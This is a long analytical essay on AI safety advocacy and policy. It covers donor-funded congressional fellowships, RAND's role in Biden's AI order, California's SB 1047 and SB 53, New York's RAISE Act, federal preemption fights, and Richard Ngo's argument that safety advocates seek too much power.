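Few people outside Washington had heard of these fellows until 13 October 2023, when Politico reported that more than a dozen of them were being paid with money from Open Philanthropy to work on AI policy. According to Lazzaro, the three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two committees that write AI law.

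Critics inferred from those facts, which nobody disputed, that the fellows steered their hosts towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would hurt AI companies now. That inference was disputed. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for AI companies to put their people where they might write AI law. Horizon is not an AI company, but its main funder, Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. His stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

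Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host decides what a fellow does (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, late 2025). The newspaper counted nine fellows who had gone to Republican offices in Congress and six who had gone to Democratic ones.

The same article has the best evidence that fellows affect policy. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow who worked in support of export controls on advanced chips at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another who studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer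 when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill, and Congress left the bill out of that year's final defence act. The profiles show that fellows worked on a policy many effective altruists favour, but not that their hosts would otherwise have opposed it, and many national security hawks wanted the same controls.

Horizon published its fellows' names, and even hostile investigators cited the list. But a constituent who met an aide in a senator's office, or read a bill the aide had worked on, would have had no reason to check it. Reporters had to connect the fellow to the office, the donor and the donor's investments before anyone could judge the interest at stake. Hosts could have avoided most of this trouble by naming each fellow's funder on their websites.

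Other donors had used the same method. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies were backing AI fellows in Congress through AAAS. These companies had a more direct interest than Moskovitz did, which weakens the case against Horizon in particular but adds to the reasons for changing the rules.

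### RAND and President Biden's order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In mid-December Politico reported on the role played in the order by the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that had long advised the Pentagon. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was well known among effective altruists and had served in Biden's White House. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on subjects that included risks from advanced AI.

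The most important provisions, in section 4, required companies training the largest models to tell the government about the training and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for this section. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses informed the order and new export controls. How much of the order's final wording came from RAND remains disputed.

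Senator Ted Cruz went much further in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican. He noted that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made in testimony the month before. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone in the White House could have read the public testimony, and other experts had proposed similar measures. Cruz also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but Matheny had left it in December 2023.

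Cruz's larger charge was that the order protected established companies from competition. The order did place heavy requirements on developers, but its reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used in training at the time. A start-up would not have reached it soon. Anthropic and OpenAI would have been among the first companies that had to comply.

Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained in 2026 cover an earlier case. While serving in the White House, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded almost entirely with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan became one of the main architects of Biden's limits on chip exports. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so no donor paid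 for his government work. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. The documents show a close network but are poor evidence that a donor gave orders.

The same Act makes such arrangements hard to trace. Agencies need not report their borrowed staff to the government's central personnel office, as Cruz pointed out in a Senate Commerce Committee release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. He asked how agencies had met the order's many deadlines after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and suggested that outside groups might be supplying the rest of the staff. In July 2024 he sent the question to four agencies, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported, and asked the Commerce Department for a list of names, duties and agreements. The request was fair, but in the same letter, which the Senate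 Commerce Committee (2024) also published, he had already concluded that large AI companies were influencing the administration's policy from the inside.

### The House Science Committee's questions

On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee raised a different problem in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up Biden's new AI Safety Institute. The institute planned to fund outside research, and Politico reported that NIST intended to work with RAND. The members asked NIST how it would choose recipients and requested a briefing.

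The House lawmakers also doubted the quality of AI safety research. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes their complaint that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from outside criticism. Their statement, the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), added that sound tests for new models could take years and that NIST should not rush.

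Their complaint applies to fellowships too. If one foundation finances the researchers, the think tank that cites them and the aide who reads the think tank's report, an official may mistake one opinion for three independent ones. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and a person close to it told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation. But a programme can end up with a narrow range of views without screening anyone, because people who already fear advanced AI are more likely to apply. A balance of Republicans and Democrats does not rule this out, since members of both parties can hold the same view of extinction risk. Horizon could settle much of the argument by surveying its fellows on AI risk and publishing the results.

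### Britain's advisers in 2023

British advocates gained influence faster and more openly. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. It chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had just published an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had begun to warn of catastrophe, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later joined the American institute. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, helped organise the summit at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models.

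Politico reported that people and organisations with ties to effective altruism had become prominent in this work. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 civil society groups and individuals wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity, and complained that he had invited technology companies while shutting out the workers and communities that AI was already affecting. The objection about hidden funding was weaker in Britain, because ministers appointed the advisers publicly to a body with a public budget. The critics objected to which experts the government chose and which risks it focused on.

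The taskforce also lasted. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, continued its work after Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025. No statute protected it, but it had built a technical staff that both governments found useful, and Labour had no political reason to disown it.

### What survived the order's revocation

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duties ended. The Senate Commerce Committee letter quotes RAND researchers, who warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider something more permanent.

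Advocates still disagree about whether the order was a mistake. One who had lobbied Congress argued in 2025 that it did little for safety, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway, and that it tied a neutral subject to one party. He thought advocates should have refused to back measures without sponsors from both parties. Another replied that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, and that making companies report dangers gives them a reason to reduce those dangers. Even 15 months of reporting might have seemed worthwhile to someone who expected very powerful systems within a few years, but someone who expected a longer contest had more to lose by tying the issue to a president who might leave office.

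In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to put more weight on national security and competitiveness, but it remained inside NIST and continued to test models. Trump also withdrew Biden's last and broadest rule on chip exports. The basic restrictions from 2022 stayed in place, but his administration later allowed some sales to China.

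Many of the people stayed in the field too. Pirate Wires found that most of Biden's senior AI advisers had moved to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies. They could no longer write executive orders, but they could brief the people who did. If most fellows stay in policy, training them may have a longer effect than any order they help to draft. Career staff can stay on under a new president, provided he does not see them as loyal to his predecessor.

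### Whether Biden's support made Republicans hostile

Many advocates believe that Biden's embrace of AI safety turned Republicans against it, and some evidence supports them. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order. In his letter to RAND, Cruz called the safety standards "woke" and treated them as an extension of online censorship. He later asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups were illegally lobbying on AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British institute that Flynn had co-founded.

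But polarisation was far from complete. In February 2024, four months after the order, three House Republicans joined three Democrats in requesting an additional $10 million for Biden's institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, had signed the critical letter to NIST two months earlier. He evidently wanted the institute to do better work, not to disappear. That September, the Republican-led Science Committee approved a bill to establish such a centre in law, Tech Policy Press reported. The bill never became law, but the committee's approval is hard to explain if Biden's order had turned Republicans against the whole subject.

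Trump's administration then moved towards policies it had mocked. By May 2026 it was close to adopting many of Biden's, Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks later Trump abandoned a planned AI executive order after lobbying by David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Kahn also found that much of Trump's movement wanted regulation. In early June Trump signed an order after all. It asks developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

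Biden's name gave Cruz an easy way to attack the 2023 order and probably made it easier to revoke. It does not explain why Trump hesitated over his own order in May 2026, when technology executives were pressuring him. They would have had the same commercial reasons to resist if Biden had never signed anything. Fellows and think tanks also deserve little credit for the reversal. The June order concentrates on cybersecurity, which suggests that officials were reacting to what the new models could do.

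### The fellowships and institutes in 2026

The fellowships have continued despite the publicity. Horizon is training its largest cohort and has recruited for 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation now runs a conservative counterpart that teaches AI policy to mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. Hammond told Transformer that technical talent is especially scarce on the right. A Republican office can now find an adviser without relying on a programme that began with effective altruist money. Matheny still leads RAND. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

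Biden's institute, since renamed, may even receive the money its first supporters requested. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package Congress advanced in January allowed it up to $10 million, the amount Obernolte and his colleagues had sought two years earlier.

Congress could also hire more experts of its own. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls for rebuilding the in-house technology office that Newt Gingrich's Republican majority closed in 1995. Experts on public salaries would not need a donor's money, which would remove the hardest question about Horizon. But Congress could close a new office as it closed the old one, and legislators who need help with a bill this year cannot wait for a new agency. Until Congress pays for enough experts, it will keep borrowing them, and whoever lends them will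 have some say over which experts it hears.

Executive action remains as easy to undo as it was in January 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then fully lifted them that same month. Members of both parties had demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. In September a bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to advance AI legislation, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported. The most detailed proposal is a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents. A later president could not revoke such a law alone. The draft would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three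 years.

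## Writing state AI safety laws with elected sponsors

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of the largest AI models, but two states have. In California, state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. In New York, the legislature passed Assembly member Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to weaken it. Wiener and Bores already held office when they took up the subject, so their bills are a test of the advice that effective altruists should work through sitting politicians.

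### How SB 1047 began

Wiener sought out AI safety advocates at least as much as they sought him out. He became interested in AI in 2023, when he went to a series of San Francisco "salons" where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. One person who explained AI risk to him hadn't known that states had senators, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. Wiener also contacted the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks. CAIS then set up a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose policy counsel, quoted in Pirate Wires (2024), said it was created "partially" because Wiener had approached them.

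In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which means they help draft it and argue for it alongside the legislator. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The CAIS Action Fund supplied technical knowledge, and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode, brought young activists. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with no roots in effective altruism, wanted a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which Wiener added to the bill. Opponents claimed that CAIS effectively drafted the bill. Supporters agree that many specifics came from the sponsors, but Wiener decided which amendments to accept, and he rejected some that would have made things easier for him.

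Early support for SB 1047 was narrow. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists 41 organisations in favour and nine business associations opposed. Many of the supporters were AI safety research groups, AI safety student clubs or small technology companies, and an ironworkers' council was one of the few exceptions. Wiener had told Semafor in February that he had expected people to yell at him but had mostly heard praise. The state Senate passed the bill in May almost unopposed.

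### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. It also included comparable damage by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act would be a serious crime for a person.

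Before training such a model, a developer would have needed security against theft, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety plan that described its tests. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general.

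For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. At the $100 million minimum, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Employees who reported violations would have had legal protection.

The stricter April version required a developer either to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities or to adopt safeguards before training. A new state division would have issued guidance and reviewed the certificates. By August Wiener had dropped the division and the perjury clause, partly in response to industry criticism. The scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, told KQED that the result was "watered down" and mainly symbolic. His description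 understates the final text, which still included the release ban and annual audits.

### Why companies and investors opposed it

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they and their trade associations objected that it would regulate how companies build models instead of the harms people cause with them. OpenAI added that weapons of mass destruction were a matter for the federal government. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Judiciary Committee that the April version would entrench the largest companies.

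Defenders of open models had a better case than most of the bill's opponents. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and its developer cannot recall it. These defenders feared that the shutdown rule would make open release impossible, so Wiener limited the rule to copies that the developer controls. But a developer still had to take reasonable care about what strangers might do with a modified copy, unless the modification was itself a very expensive training run. No company can test every change that someone else might make. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* predicted that this legal risk would gradually end the open release of the most advanced models. The prediction had some basis in the bill's text, though nobody can say whether it would have come true.

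Other claims about the bill were inaccurate. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, warned that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) pointed out that the bill at that stage asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty. Some investors also spread a rumour that start-up founders would go to jail. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) recalls that the Brookings Institution rejected this claim. The rumour probably grew out of the bill's perjury clause, but that clause would not have covered honest mistakes, because perjury means lying knowingly.

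Anthropic took a middle position, wanting developers to write their own safety plans and face liability only if a catastrophe followed from a plan that fell short of good practice. Wiener was reluctant to give up all enforcement before a disaster, but he accepted many of the company's proposals, and Anthropic then cautiously favoured the bill. Elon Musk also became an ally, despite having called Wiener an "utter scumbag", according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

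### The attacks on the sponsors

Some opponents criticized the people behind the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that when someone posted a list of supporters with links to effective altruism, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things". Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* described a movement backed by billionaires, starting with Sam Bankman-Fried, who by then was in prison. The links were real, as CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

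Supporters answered mostly by pointing to people outside the movement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed the bill, and so did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Wiener and his co-sponsors told Lovely that they worried more about catastrophes well short of extinction. A poll whose wording both sides had agreed on found that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

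These answers are good but incomplete. A group's funding is not evidence of whether an audit requirement is sensible, but it does help show whether legislators are hearing independent advice. The April list of supporters suggests that at first they mostly heard from one community. The later coalition was much broader, though some of the actors who joined it were worried about their jobs and likenesses and doubted the catastrophic risks.

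The conflict-of-interest charge was more specific. On 19 July 2024, Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched three days earlier and sold AI safety tools. He might profit if the bill forced developers to test and audit their models. Gray Swan (2024) replied within a week that it had no position on the bill and would never be a compliance auditor. This only partly answered the charge, because a developer legally required to test its models might buy Gray Swan's tools even if another company did the audit. But Hendrycks gave up his entire stake, which one supporter valued at about $20 million, and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. After that he had no obvious financial interest in the bill.

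Opponents had interests of their own. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote an influential article in *Fortune* claiming that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI. Lovely noted that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed her billion-dollar start-up and that readers were not told. Hendrycks, at least, was open about what he sold or gave up, so critics could check it.

### What decided the veto

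Both houses passed the final bill in late August by about three to one. The Assembly's vote still fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and the legislature had not overridden one in more than four decades, so the decision rested with Newsom.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) discusses the bill's content and does not mention effective altruism. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, though smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had offered none of this advice while there was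 time to use it.

Wiener had a point, since hardly anyone in the debate had asked for rules on small models, and opponents had feared them. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that, days before the veto, Newsom said a bill like this can depend on how persuasive the last caller was. Opponents had good access to him. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* noted that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, an investor who had long supported Newsom, also fought the bill. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress opposed it too, which gave Newsom political cover. CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Jason Matheny founded, reported that observers saw the lobbying and the congressional opposition as key factors in the veto.

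This is decent evidence that industry pressure mattered, but there is much less evidence that the attacks on effective altruism did. Legislators had heard those attacks for weeks and passed the bill anyway. Some of the people who made them, such as Tan, were influential, but that does not show that the attacks themselves persuaded Newsom. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote in a letter that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks". Her objection was about which risks deserve a law, and people with no opinion on effective altruism make it too.

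In 2025 Newsom signed a bill by the same author, sponsored by two of the same three groups. If the sponsors' links to effective altruism had been his main problem with the vetoed bill, he would have had nearly as much reason to reject this one. The comparison is imperfect because the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, had replaced the CAIS Action Fund, the most heavily attacked sponsor. Also, nobody has published what callers told Newsom in private. The attacks may have energised investors or made some politicians wary, but the content of the vetoed bill and the power of its opponents are enough to explain the veto.

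### SB 53

After the veto, some supporters wanted revenge through a broad alliance with unions and critics of technology. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, instead suggested splitting it into parts that might pass separately, such as audits, transparency and whistleblower protection. Wiener more or less did this with SB 53, which began in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute.

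Newsom had meanwhile appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise him. Supporters of SB 1047 had expected little from the group because Li was one of their leading opponents. But in June 2025 it recommended that developers disclose more about safety and report serious incidents, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around its proposals. Newsom would have found it hard to veto a bill that followed advice he had asked for. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and most other companies opposed it less fiercely than they had opposed SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

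The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and creates the group that will plan CalCompute. It does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not let the state stop a release.

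### How Bores got a vote on the RAISE Act

Bores, a former software engineer with a master's degree in computer science, made AI safety his first priority after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The RAISE Act, which he wrote with state senator Andrew Gounardes, kept that bill's most controversial rule, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or of doing $1 billion of damage.

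In New York, the Speaker of the Assembly and the majority leader of the Senate decide which bills reach the floor, and either can block a bill that most legislators support by never scheduling a vote. Technology companies were lobbying hard against the RAISE Act, with an implied threat to spend money against legislators who helped it. Allowing a vote was therefore risky for the leaders, who had to protect their members.

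According to his supporters, Bores overcame this by using goodwill he had built up with the leadership. A legislator who is useful and loyal can occasionally ask for a vote that the leaders would rather avoid, but each request makes the next one harder, so Bores had less influence left for his other bills. He also knew the text well enough to answer hostile questions on the floor himself, which few sponsors of AI bills can do. Both houses passed the bill easily in June 2025.

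Outsiders cannot measure this kind of credit, and the fullest account comes from a donor who was raising money for Bores's campaign for Congress. Still, Bores had credit to trade because he had already served in the legislature and worked on other issues. An outside group could not have bought him this standing, and a newly elected effective altruist would not have had it.

### What the sponsors gave up

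Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year. Hochul used this power to bring the RAISE Act close to SB 53, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
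|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for such models | Main duties as in SB 53 |
| **Safety plan** | Written before training; published with redactions | Published and followed | Written before release; published with redactions | Published and followed |
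| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **Release** | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

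The release ban was the greatest loss, because under either law a company can publish a description of a serious danger and still release the model, provided it follows its own plan. An advocate made the same complaint about Biden's order. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest company that bears the main duties, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

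In some respects the new laws are as strong as the earlier bills or stronger. SB 1047's percentage fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, while California can fine a company under SB 53 for a missing report or a broken promise even if nobody has been hurt. New York's law also keeps the 72-hour deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A company can no longer quietly abandon its safety policy, because it has to publish the change and may have to defend it.

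Advocates have mostly accepted weaker bills in exchange for getting them passed. Eric Neyman, who urged AI safety supporters to give to both men's campaigns for Congress, called SB 1047 his favourite AI safety bill but said SB 53 was the best one that had passed anywhere in the country. He was also pleased about the RAISE Act, even "in a weakened form".

Whether they were right depends on what they could have got by holding out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak law is worth a quarter as much as the strong one and has a 90% chance of enactment. Then insisting on the strong law makes sense only if its chance is above 22.5%. Newsom had already vetoed a strong bill and Hochul was unwilling to sign one, so the real chance was probably lower. The calculation leaves out later effects. A weak law gives regulators experience and evidence for a stronger one, but it also lets politicians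 claim that they have dealt with the problem.

### The fight over federal preemption

Opponents of SB 1047 often said that the federal government should set the rules. Lovely pointed out that Republicans were promising to block significant federal legislation, so waiting for federal rules probably meant having none. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after governors from both parties and child safety groups objected to it.

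SB 53 and the RAISE Act did not start this fight, since neither had passed when the House voted. SB 1047 had already failed. Supporters of the ban complained that states had introduced about a thousand AI bills that year, most of them on subjects such as deepfakes, hiring and children. Colorado had already enacted a law against algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 probably helped persuade AI companies that a single state could threaten them, but they would have had reasons to seek preemption even if Wiener had never written it.

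The states' success later drew federal opposition. A draft executive order that leaked in November 2025 criticised California's new law for resting on speculation about catastrophic risk. President Trump's final order, signed on 11 December, dropped that passage and named only Colorado's law. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. Republicans in Congress also tried and failed to add preemption to that year's defence act.

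Opponents also kept attacking the motives of AI safety groups. Zeff reported that in October 2025, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon each suggested that some of these groups were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. Newsom had already signed SB 53 by then, which suggests that passing a mild bill does not end such attacks.

Preemption is a serious danger for advocates only if Congress blocks state laws without replacing them. Companies that must already follow California's rules have more reason to accept a federal standard, so advocates can offer to give up the state laws in exchange for one. Under the draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, advocates would lose the state laws for a time but gain the outside audits that Wiener had to leave out of SB 53.

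## The objection that AI safety advocates seek too much power

Senator Cruz and the investors who fought SB 1047 had obvious reasons to question the motives of AI safety groups. Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI, made a similar criticism from inside the community in July 2024, while the bill was still before the California legislature. He argued that AI safety advocates seek power more than most comparable groups do, and that other people will resist them however good their intentions are.

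### Ngo's argument

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) uses "structural power-seeking" to mean actions that tend to increase a group's power, whatever its motives. His examples are raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control which values AI systems acquire, giving preference in hiring and grants to people who worry about AI risk, withholding research and models, and recruiting students. He doesn't think any of these is wrong in itself, since nobody gets anything done without some power. When a reader asked whether going to a networking event would count, Ngo replied that one event would not, but taking every chance to pitch oneself to the most powerful people around would.

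He gives three reasons why AI safety advocates seek power more than most advocacy groups do. They tend to judge actions by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. They also feel unusual urgency, because many of them believe the rest of the world will act too late. And they have concentrated on recruiting elites with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and its subject is abstract. In the discussion that followed, he added a fourth reason, the community's rapid growth.

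Outsiders can't see motives, and people who want power for themselves also have good arguments for getting it. So people often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it, which Ngo considers sensible when so many arguments are self-serving. He attributes several kinds of backlash to this way of judging, including attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the growth of a movement to speed up AI and keep it open-source. He warns against overreacting to bad publicity, because avoiding it is often worse than enduring it. But the damage to a group's reputation accumulates, and a feeling of "us versus them" makes it harder for its members to think honestly.

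Ngo thinks that seeking power more tactfully in response to this objection often works for individuals but seldom for movements. To be good at politics, a movement has to recruit people who are good at it, and they may weaken the culture of honest argument that made the movement worth joining.

He also expected the contests to get harder. If AI becomes much more important, money and contacts gathered early will bring far more power later. But its importance will also attract people who are extremely good at winning power struggles, so the possible gains and losses both grow. This was a good forecast, as investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future a year later.

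Ngo recommends that advocates put more weight on legitimacy, by informing the public and creating mechanisms that stop anyone from concentrating too much power. He also recommends caring more about whether officials are competent than about whether they already worry about AI, because competent people will start to worry as the evidence improves. Following this advice would reduce some of the advocates' power, because they would find it harder to get their ideas adopted when others disagree and would put less effort into getting their own people appointed. In a later addition, he advised advocates to stop thinking it is their job to ensure that things go well, since someone who believes that will try to control other people, provoke resistance, become more worried and try to take still more control.

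Some evidence supports the advice about competence. Britain's AI Security Institute survived a change of government because both parties found its technical staff useful. President Trump's order of June 2026 also suggests that officials who had mocked AI safety could change course once they saw what new models could do. But in that order Trump only asked companies to submit their models for review, which is much less than many advocates think necessary.

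### The replies to Ngo

Some readers first objected that Ngo worked for OpenAI, which was trying to build the most powerful technology in history and stood to gain if its critics lost influence. One compared him to a tobacco company employee advising health campaigners, and said that the employee's advice might be good but he should say where he works. Ngo then added a disclaimer and a note that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too. He explained that he had left companies out because everyone already knew this about them.

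By late summer 2026, when he was working independently, Ngo admitted that fear of OpenAI's executives had governed many of his actions there. His critics were right to worry about the job's influence on him. But he has kept the argument since leaving. A passage from his 2026 writing, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, lists "Trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously" among the strategies likely to repeat old mistakes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people at most tasks.)

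Others doubted Ngo's comparison. One reader asked whether the Sierra Club, the Anti-Defamation League or the Fabian Society really sought less power than AI safety groups. Ngo conceded that he couldn't be sure, and nobody has measured it. Another reader pointed out that the Gates Foundation raises billions and lobbies dozens of governments. The example is awkward because there are so many conspiracy theories about Bill Gates, but the foundation has achieved a great deal despite them. If ordinary advocacy groups attract similar hostility and still succeed, the hostility Ngo describes is a normal part of politics, and advocates have less reason to change strategy.

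A third group of critics replied that AI companies seek far more power than the people trying to restrain them do. In their view, much of what Ngo calls power-seeking is an attempt to stop his former employer. This point matters morally, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks advocates should give up. But it does not contradict Ngo's prediction, because a voter or senator can distrust both the companies and the advocates.

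One reader thought that Ngo's remedies would fail because neither competent officials nor a respected movement would adopt measures strict enough to prevent a catastrophe. The reader argued that people with a rare understanding of the problem would have to hold power. Ngo answered that people who expect catastrophe are prone to overrate plans that give them power. Who is right depends on how strict the measures have to be. California and New York needed only ordinary majorities to pass laws that make companies publish safety plans, but both governors refused to let the state block the release of a dangerous model. The reader's argument has merit if preventing a catastrophe requires the power to block releases.

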